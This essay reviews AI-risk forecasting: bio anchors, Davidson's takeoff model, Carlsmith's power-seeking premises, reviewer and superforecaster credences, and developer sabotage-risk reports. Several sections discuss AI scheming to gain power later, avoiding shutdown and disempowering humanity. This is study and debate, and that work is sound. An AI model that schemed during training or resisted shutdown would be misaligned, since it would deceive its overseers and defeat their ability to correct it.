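A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky in rejecting the list of anchors can't express that by changing the weights. Setting all six to zero leaves no forecast, and the 10% that Cotra kept back covers only the case where the anchors are too low. The report's structure made it possible for Yudkowsky to say exactly what he rejected, but not to calculate a different date from that rejection.

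### What became of the 2050 forecast

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks she would probably give an earlier date now. He puts current forecasts of AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. This is his impression, not a survey, and forecasters with a more demanding definition of AGI may well give later dates. Nothing has falsified Cotra's distribution, which gave a 10% chance by 2031, but it now looks too slow, and he traces most of the problem to one input.

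Cotra assumed that algorithms would become roughly 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI figures that Alexander cites, the true rate was about 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the second by about 59,000. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were much more accurate.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because she thought narrow, well-defined tasks would improve faster than general intelligence. The adjustment went the wrong way, but it wasn't the main error. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 68% a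 year, so without the adjustment she would have closed less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Later research found that progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image-recognition task was an easy one.

Cotra warned in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that she expected many readers to change her assumptions. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this warning and argued more generally that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also objected that she had entered some key rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the result too confident. Both critics identified a particular part of the model, and both were largely right.

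The anchors attracted more ridicule and seem to have mattered less. Alexander writes that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on a brain with a horizon of hours to days. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to overturn the calculation, but Alexander thinks none has arrived by 2026 and that progress has remained fairly measurable in terms of computation. He still credits Yudkowsky for expecting AI before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because people would find better ones.

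In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's rates to calculate a date of 2030, which Alexander takes as vindication of the basic approach. But Crox used Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, in which AI also speeds up its own development, so his result is better evidence about the successor than about the original.

### Takeoff speeds as a simulation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find automating the tasks profitable and could do it within a year if they prioritised it.

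He first divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective computation the second kind of AI needs for its training, where "effective" means that an algorithm twice as good counts as twice the computation. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seems possible to him. The speed is how fast the largest training run grows, which depends on

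effective computation = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

If people invest but AI doesn't help, he expects about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition's four orders of magnitude would take 8 years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.

Davidson then includes AI's contribution. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. It can rise up to eightfold if AI workers far outnumber the humans they replaced, although the tasks left to humans still limit the gain. In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Davidson applies the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms. Faster research produces more effective computation, which allows more tasks to be automated, which speeds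 up research again. With his best guesses for every input, the transition now takes about five years.

Finally, he ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random between cautious and aggressive values. He linked some inputs, so that a run with fast growth in spending on algorithms tended to have fast growth in spending on chips. He also redrew inputs that implied AI could already automate more of the economy than it did, which lowered the typical distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The median transition fell to about three years.

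When one of Davidson's inputs changes, the simulation recalculates everything that depends on it. A reader of Carlsmith's report has to keep track of such connections alone, including how human institutions affect three of his premises. The simulation can also produce results that few people would reach by intuition. For example, if the training requirement for AGI stays fixed, a larger gap between that requirement and the one for weaker AI makes the transition slower but brings AGI sooner, because weaker AI becomes useful earlier and helps develop more capable AI.

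The website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own inputs and see the results. Davidson also ranked the inputs by their effect on the speed of the transition, with the training requirement for AGI first and the distance second. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median transition shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

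Some objections don't correspond to any input in the model. Davidson assumes that AI improves smoothly as research effort grows, that companies deploy it without delay, and that training data can be left out. He states these assumptions and guesses which way each one shifts the result, but a critic who wants to replace one has to rewrite the model. Trent Kannegieter sent Davidson a review with five independent arguments for later dates and published it with Davidson's encouragement. Crox's corrections implied earlier dates. Both could start from Davidson's model, whereas Yudkowsky had to reject Cotra's.

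Davidson reached his own view by adjusting the simulation's output by eye, mainly to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model omits. The table gives the simulation's and Davidson's estimates of the number of years within which the transition will be over, at five levels of probability.

| Probability | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
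| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The medians barely differ, but his probability of a transition of less than ten months is twice the simulation's. A critic can recompute the simulation's figures in the middle column, but can only argue with him about his own figures in the last column.

The inputs also depend on judgement. Davidson puts the distance at four orders of magnitude, and lists evidence from existing AI systems (which suggests about five), brain sizes (about two), the need for long-horizon training (more than five) and the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job (fewer). He gives no weights or formula for getting from these to four, so a reader can substitute a different number but can't recalculate his.

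### *Scheming AIs*

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith settles the whole question the way Davidson settled that one input. He asks whether an AI system that performs well in training might be doing so to gain power later, a behaviour he calls scheming. His credence in scheming, as distinct from catastrophe, is about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary machine learning methods and that the systems are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

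The input is a long list of arguments for and against expecting scheming. One argument for is that many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, provided that performing well in training really is a good way to gain power. Training might produce one of these goals by chance, or push a system towards one because that is an easy way to improve its performance. One argument against is that scheming may not be such a good strategy, since training could still change the goals that the system was trying to protect. A schemer must also do extra reasoning about its plan, which might reduce its performance, and developers may be able to increase such pressures against scheming on purpose.

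Carlsmith weighs these arguments in detail and then states one number. Recomputing it would take a starting probability and a figure for how strongly each argument should shift it, and he supplies neither. Suppose a reader begins at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the arguments in favour multiply the odds by 6 while those against halve them:

1/9 × 6 × 1/2 = 1/3,

which is 25%. Another reader begins at even odds, doubles them for the arguments in favour and divides by 6 for those against. This also gives 1/3. Now a critic refutes every argument against scheming. The first reader should move to 40% and the second to 67%, and nothing in Carlsmith's 25% tells us which of them he resembles.

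Even separate figures for each argument wouldn't be enough, because the arguments overlap. Several on both sides depend on whether scheming would succeed in gaining power, so multiplying their effects as if they were independent would count that consideration more than once.

The inventory still seems a reasonable choice for this question, because the arguments don't all have to hold and a chain would have wrongly suggested that they do. Critics can show that a specific argument fails or add one that Carlsmith missed, but only he can say how that affects his number.

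### Verdicts in words

The risk reports that AI developers have begun to publish end in a verbal judgment rather than an overall probability. In October 2025 Anthropic released a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on whether misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a catastrophe. The company made general claims about the model and its circumstances, gave evidence for them, and considered particular ways harm could occur. It concluded that the risk was "very low" but not completely negligible. In its February 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reached nearly the same conclusion.

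METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did an external review of Anthropic's pilot report. It agreed with the level of risk that Anthropic had assigned but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. A reviewer who thinks one of the credences in Carlsmith's chain of premises is too high has to accept a lower product or raise another credence to compensate. But Anthropic gave no rule for getting from its claims to its verdict, so METR could find parts of the argument weak and still accept the verdict. METR may have been right to do so, if the remaining evidence was strong enough, but a reader can't check this by calculation.

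A reviewer of such a report can dispute a factual claim, argue that the evidence doesn't support it, or point to a route to harm that Anthropic overlooked. A verdict of "very low" risk is much harder to dispute. One person might take it to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in a million, yet both could endorse it. A reviewer who would call the risk "low" can't show that the company is wrong without knowing where "very low" ends and "low" begins.

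A precise figure might imply more knowledge than anyone has about a new model. Muehlhauser's advice allowed for numbers that rest on judgement, provided the author says so. Anthropic could follow it by stating a rough upper limit, such as one in a thousand, and naming the claims that would raise the limit if they were false.

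## What reviewers did with the separate premises

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked a group of reviewers to give their own probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises. They could dispute his numbers directly, whereas METR could say that parts of Anthropic's argument were weak but had no probabilities to dispute.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy's form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, has twenty questions. Reviewers first said whether the project made sense to them and whether they found the report clear and convincing. Then, for each stage of the argument, they read a short summary, said whether it persuaded them, and gave a rough probability for the premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Finally, they gave an overall probability and said whether Open Philanthropy could publish their answers, with or without their names.

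Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible", and suggested estimating them by comparing bets. Suppose you could win $10,000 by betting either that Kanye West will become the next president or that a ten-sided die will land on 1. If you would choose the die, you think his chance is below 10%.

Twelve reviewers agreed to have their reviews published, two of them anonymously, and Carlsmith added replies to their comments. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format, so reviewers' opinions may have varied more than the published reviews show.

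The reviewers had all seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, and some kept them. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" about the alignment premise, and also used Carlsmith's figures for two other premises. Four of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for incentives chose his 80%. Some reviewers may have agreed only because they had no strong view of their own.

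### Twelve sets of credences

The table lists the reviewers from highest to lowest overall estimate, with Carlsmith's 2021 figures for comparison. The last column shows the product of each reviewer's credences, where the reviewer gave enough of them to calculate it.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall | Product |
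|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% | 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Joseph Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |
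| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 1.7% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | – |
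| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed Carlsmith's premises. He left out the one about incentives, gave alignment difficulty a probability conditional only on feasibility, and merged the last three into one. Thorstad, a philosopher, gave an overall estimate of about one in five million, and Soares's estimate is more than three million times as high.

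Reviewers' estimates vary most for the disempowerment and alignment premises. They range from well under 1% to 95% for disempowerment, and from 0.1% to 80% for alignment even when Soares's estimate is excluded. The lowest estimate for the catastrophe premise is lower still, but the computer scientist who gave it may have misread the premise.

Thorstad and the computer scientist account for much of this spread. Without them, the highest figures for alignment and disempowerment are only about five times the lowest, but those for feasibility and high-impact failure are still about nine times the lowest. Reviewers broadly agree on incentives and catastrophe, where the highest figure is about twice the lowest.

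The optimists reached their low estimates for different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely to be feasible by 2070 but would very probably do great damage if people built them and found them hard to align. The engineer considers feasibility almost certain but expects early failures and feedback to prevent serious damage. If they had stated only their 2%, they would have seemed to agree, even though evidence that APS systems were arriving early would worry Wallace much more than the engineer.

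Multiplying the median credences for the six premises gives about 9%, but the median overall estimate is below 3%. One very low credence is enough to make a reviewer's product small, but these low figures have little effect on the medians because different reviewers gave them to different premises.

In the note raising his own estimate to more than 10%, Carlsmith doesn't give the reviews as a reason. Open Philanthropy first published ten reviews, then added Lifland's in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023. The first ten had a median estimate of 2% and a mean of about 16%, so they could have moved his estimate up or down.

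### Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner

Separate credences also let a reader break down the disagreement between two people. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave credences that multiply to about 44%, while Aschenbrenner's multiply to about 0.5%. The first product is about 84 times the second. Dividing Kokotajlo's credence for each premise by Aschenbrenner's, in the order of the table, gives

3.1 × 1.1 × 1.9 × 1.4 × 4.75 × 2.0 ≈ 84,

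where the total uses the unrounded ratios. Disempowerment contributes the most, a factor of 4.75, and feasibility comes next with 3.1. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's credence for disempowerment and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise to about 2.5%. Adopting Kokotajlo's figure for feasibility as well would take it to 7.6%.

They had very different expectations about both premises. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of APS systems was 2030. He thought humanity could miss out on useful warning shots in many ways, and he was pessimistic about how well it would respond to the ones it got.

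Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to arrive after other very capable AI, when many AI systems could help contain them. He compared a misaligned AI to China, which he described as a misaligned power that other countries still keep in check even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He thought that if an AI began to take over, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the AI's data centres. He also considered society too cautious about new technology, citing the suspension of a Covid-19 vaccine over very rare side effects.

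Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems protects humans only if humans remain competitive themselves. He thought the main disagreement was about how long people without aligned APS systems could stay competitive by other means, such as cybersecurity, control over computing power, and misaligned systems that still do useful work. He expected these to help only temporarily, at best. How long they would help is still a hard question, but it is much narrower than whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

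The factor of 4.75 is less exact than it looks. Aschenbrenner says that his 20% for disempowerment mostly counts catastrophic cases and leaves out takeovers by subtly misaligned systems. If he had included those, he would have put catastrophe below 50%. He therefore answered a narrower question about disempowerment than the one in the form. It's safer to compare the two reviewers on the last two premises combined, where they differ by a factor of about 9.

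Kokotajlo's six credences also don't explain his overall probability of 65%, which is well above their product of 44%. Even certainty about any one premise wouldn't raise the product to 65%. He was asked for the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises hold, which has to equal the product if the credences are consistent. He may have answered the broader question of how likely an AI catastrophe is by any route. He may also have distrusted the product, since he worried about multiplying many stages and thought pessimists deserved at least some deference. A critic who persuaded him to lower one of the six credences couldn't tell how far his 65% should fall.

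### Objections that the credences don't show

Aschenbrenner gave the alignment premise the same 40% as Carlsmith, but most of his 40% covered systems that are only subtly misaligned. His example was an AI that tries to maximise economic output and understands what that means, but undervalues opera. He found the separate probabilities less useful from this premise onwards because they didn't distinguish such a system from one that deceives people for twenty years. Carlsmith objected that most misaligned systems would be neither, and that the typical danger was a system whose goals had nothing to do with what humans care about.

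Garfinkel called alignment the most important point of disagreement and gave it 15%. Readers can see from this where he differs from Carlsmith, but his reasons concern the concepts in the premises. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he objects to describing AI systems as having "objectives", because the word makes people imagine restless, single-minded agents. His counterexample is a couch potato who thinks about going to the gym and decides to stay in. The couch potato makes plans and understands what power is, but isn't trying to get much of it. If he were a balance of objectives, each pursued with extreme force, building him would be like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stays still. Garfinkel doubts that people work this way, and sees no reason to assume that AI systems must.

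Carlsmith answered that the hard part is building something as harmless as a couch potato that also outperforms the best humans at science, strategy or persuasion. But he granted that some excellent scientists are much like couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more inclined to seek power.

The two men also meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel meant improving a system's behaviour by running simulations, so he couldn't see how a simple neural network could plan once its parameters were fixed. Carlsmith meant choosing an action by predicting its effects, which he thought such a network could do. Both gave 80% to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build systems that plan, but they weren't judging quite the same claim.

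Garfinkel also found the fourth and fifth premises hard to judge separately. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth could come from a pandemic, a financial crash or a wasteful policy, and some of these would suggest a much more dangerous kind of misalignment than others. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that it was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any damage.

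Despite these objections, Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost everything else on the subject. The discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part.

### Instrumental convergence

Garfinkel's most far-reaching objection is to Carlsmith's use of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith argues that if an APS system misbehaves on some inputs because of a problem with its objectives, it will probably also seek power on some inputs. Garfinkel accepts a more abstract claim, that harmful ways of gaining power would best serve the vast majority of the objectives that a system with a detailed model of the world could have. But developers don't pick objectives at random from that set, and he doesn't see why the systems they train should have objectives like most of those in it.

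He gives the example of an AI system that learns from human feedback. Its trainers don't want it to hurt anyone or walk through fire exits. They penalise anything close to violence in many situations, but the training environment contains only one fire exit. In a new building the system still avoids violence but walks through other fire exits, so it is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith called the example useful and said he should be clearer about objectives that work more like rules about how to act than like outcomes to achieve.

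Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes many journeys possible, so almost any goal concerning the car's movements would favour it. But if people consistently penalise the car for starting its engine, it will learn to stay put. Giving the car a thousand more speeds would greatly increase the number of goals that favour starting the engine, but training it to leave the engine off would be just as easy.

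Carlsmith was more worried about scheming, because trainers who reward a schemer's good behaviour also reinforce the motive behind it. But he admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he should say explicitly how much of the argument depends on it.

Thorstad's review had also asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

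1. Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many agents will therefore pursue power.
3. Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they will permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the third claim is strong enough for Carlsmith's conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

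Thorstad then looks at the evidence that training could produce AI systems without such scruples. In one standard example, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. He put this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do, because a system that wanted to disempower humanity wouldn't announce its plans, as Thorstad himself says.

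His criticism of the mathematical case is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 about agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. Roughly, an action that leads to more options than another is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is best under most rearrangements. In a simple case, a patient agent can settle in any of three states, including shutdown, and the states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is the best choice in only two of the six possible orders.

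Thorstad replies that counting rearrangements is weak evidence of which rewards an agent will end up with. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is easy on paper, but he could not easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Garfinkel had made much the same point with his toy car, although Thorstad doesn't cite him.

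Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem now implies that agents will tend to go there. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead recognise that Dreamland is just shutdown with extra states, the number of options is not a good guide to their behaviour. He adds that an agent could resist being switched off without taking over the world.

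These arguments show that the case for the third claim is incomplete, but not that the claim is false or that training will reliably produce the scruples Thorstad has in mind. Someone persuaded by all of them could reasonably lower Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, but would need further reasons to go as low as the 0.1% in Thorstad's review.

Carlsmith had partly conceded the point before this version of Thorstad's paper appeared. In a 2025 essay, he writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, and in a footnote he calls the 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the details. He now says that an AI must not only have some use for power but also prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative.

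He illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. Whether she tries depends on her chance of success and on four attitudes: how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Garfinkel's non-violent AI easily fits this scheme as a system with a strong aversion to violence.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument works best for an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system needn't fear failure, and if it is averse to one method, it can probably find another. He considers such a system worryingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but the case for a less powerful system requires a detailed look at its options and motives.

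Garfinkel and Thorstad had been pushing in this direction, but the resemblance doesn't prove that their reviews led Carlsmith there. Thorstad's paper discusses the 2021 report and a later book chapter, not this essay. He also restates the six premises as unconditional claims and leaves out the probabilities, which play no part in his argument. He needed only the list of premises to decide what to challenge.

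### *'Dissolving' AI Risk*

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), another critic, Alex Bates, kept Carlsmith's six steps but questioned the use of a single probability for each. Bates, whose background is in health economics, entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker offering prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates had searched the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong for models with explicit steps and a probability on each, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it.

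The Future Fund's question didn't have Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and it distinguished out-of-control AI from AI that people misuse, so Bates surveyed people interested in AI risk using versions of Carlsmith's premises adapted to it. Forty-two people replied, and 14 of them described themselves as experts or marginal experts. Bates acknowledged flaws in the survey, including that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.

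The next task was to build thousands of artificial forecasts by drawing a value for each step of the argument from the spread of answers and multiplying the values together. If an argument has only two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the product is 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. These average 25%, but three of the four are 9% or less, because a single low value is enough to make the product low.

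Bates's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%. Bates thought the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%, with about a one-in-three chance that it was below 1% and about an 8% chance that it was above 35%. The respondents' own estimates had suggested a risk of between about 10% and 50%.

The most damaging criticism was of how Bates got from this distribution to 1.6%. Bates turned each probability into odds, took the geometric mean, and converted the result back into a probability. A critic who worked at the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund, argued that this method leads to bad betting decisions. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Over many such bets you would win 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so you would turn down bets you should accept.

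The ordinary average of Bates's artificial forecasts is 9.65%, close to the roughly 9% risk before 2100 that the critic derived from the Future Fund's own figures. The fall to 1.6% therefore came from the choice of average. Bates replied that there are sound reasons to pool different people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, but that any single figure discards information and the point of the essay was the distribution. This is a fair defence of the distribution, but in making it Bates gives up most of the case for changing the headline number.

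The critic also questioned what a distribution of probabilities means. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can be described as a plain 10%, or as an even chance of facing a 19% risk or a 1% risk. The second description is useful only if someone can find out which risk they face before acting, because otherwise it means the same as 10%.

Drawing each step's answer separately creates another problem, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. In the two-step example, suppose one person answers 10% to both questions and another answers 90% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Drawing the two answers separately lowers the average to 25%, even though the answers themselves are the same. How much this lowered Bates's estimate depends on how strongly respondents' answers were correlated across steps.

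Bates also took the six steps as given. One commenter argued that allowing for uncertainty about the structure would probably raise the estimate substantially. In a second essay, Bates relaxed one structural assumption by letting alignment and catastrophe happen in either order, which lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

The survey may be more useful for showing where respondents disagreed. Those who didn't call themselves experts thought there was roughly a one-in-two chance that people could not correct a misbehaving AI, while the experts thought there was a three-in-four chance. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the experts' overall estimate and the full sample's. Its size is uncertain because there were only 14 experts, but the same premise contributed most to the gap between Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates. Bates concluded that researchers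 should spend less effort on the overall probability of catastrophe and more on questions like whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources.

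## What panels of forecasters showed about the disagreement

Disempowerment is also the premise on which Carlsmith differs most from a panel of superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters have given good probabilities for a wide range of events, though mostly events a few months or years away.

### Good Judgment's panel

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund came up with the idea of asking superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith still worked, took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

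Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, filled in nearly the same form as the 2021 reviewers. They worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their forecasts, and where others who had missed the first round could add their own. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest answers.

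| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel working alone, 2022 | Panel after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

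The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, at 1% against his 5%, but they were more worried than he was about the first three premises. Their final medians give a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. Even after the fourth premise, the two estimates are close. The panel's figures give about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and his give 13.5%.

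They disagreed about whether damage on this scale would lead to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith put the probability at 40%, and the panel put it at 5%. The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, so arguing about that premise would not resolve this disagreement.

AI expertise doesn't seem to explain the panel's optimism. In the first round, the median probability of disempowerment was 13.5% among the AI experts and 15% among the other panelists who gave a number.

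The panel's 40% for the last premise is harder to interpret. In the first round, nine superforecasters thought it at least 95% likely that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, eight thought it 20% likely or less, and only four were in between. They probably understood the premise differently, and the median is close to hardly any of their answers. This premise matters less than the disagreement about disempowerment, because replacing the panel's 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of the panel's probabilities to only 0.5%.

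### Why the panel's product and its overall figure differ

The final medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the panel's overall estimate of 1%. In the first round, the product was higher than the overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with a median of 0.3%. The two rounds together therefore don't show that chains of premises push estimates down.

The product of the median probabilities for each premise can differ from the median of the forecasters' overall estimates, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are two premises. One forecaster gives them 20% and 50%, another gives 50% and 20%, and a third gives 10% to both. Their overall estimates are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median is 10%. The median for each premise is 20%, and those multiply to 4%. If the third forecaster had given 90% to both premises, each premise's median would have been 50%, for a product of 25%,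 while the median overall estimate would still have been 10%.

The 1% is the median answer people gave when asked for the probability that all six premises hold, whereas the 0.2% is not any person's forecast.

Some forecasters were also inconsistent. Eighteen of the original 21 gave an overall risk estimate, and twelve of those estimates were close to the product of the forecaster's own six credences. Two forecasters gave overall estimates far above their products, 5% compared with about 0.007% and 15% compared with about 0.4%. Another gave an estimate somewhat below the product, 12% compared with 16%. Only the group medians are public for the final round, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% came from inconsistency and how much from the arithmetic of medians.

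Good Judgment's form included a new question on whether the product of the premise probabilities differed much from the probability the forecaster would have given directly, and in which direction. The public table of forecasts has no column for the answers. The twelve matching figures don't show whether direct estimates would have differed, because those forecasters may simply have multiplied without making a direct estimate.

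The panel also answered a broader question. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, it gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. It put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the probability of both is

0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

This is more than ten times the product of the six medians. The later deadline and the catastrophes that don't meet all of Carlsmith's premises must each account for some of the difference. But the panel's 40% probability for AGI is also hard to reconcile with its 80% probability that APS systems will be feasible by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the two estimates are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether the differences justify such a large gap.

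### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith said he had updated somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters. The written reviews he had read so far hadn't moved him much. He wasn't sure how far to defer to forecasters' bare numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, because he considers it largely a question of ethics.

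His first reason is weaker than it sounds, as he partly acknowledges. Forecasters may see the same considerations as everyone else but weigh them better. That skill might not be visible in their written arguments, so a reader could find the reviews unconvincing and still have reason to trust the probabilities.

Carlsmith also accepted that he couldn't consistently ignore the result. If higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower ones have to make him less worried. Suppose he had started at 10%, thought it 80% likely that the panel would come out below him, and would have gone up to 14% if it hadn't. His new estimate x after a low result has to satisfy

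0.80 × x + 0.20 × 14% = 10%,

which makes it 9%. He hadn't written down a prediction beforehand, but thought he would have expected the panel to come out lower. A small update is therefore reasonable for him, though readers can't check it, because he gave neither a new overall figure nor new credences for the premises.

The remaining disagreement is also larger than the gap between 5% and 1%. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% before the superforecasters began, so it was at least ten times theirs.

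### The persuasion tournament

While Good Judgment's project was under way, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological threats. They worked in teams on 59 questions and could win prizes for persuading others and for accurately forecasting nearer-term events.

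The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

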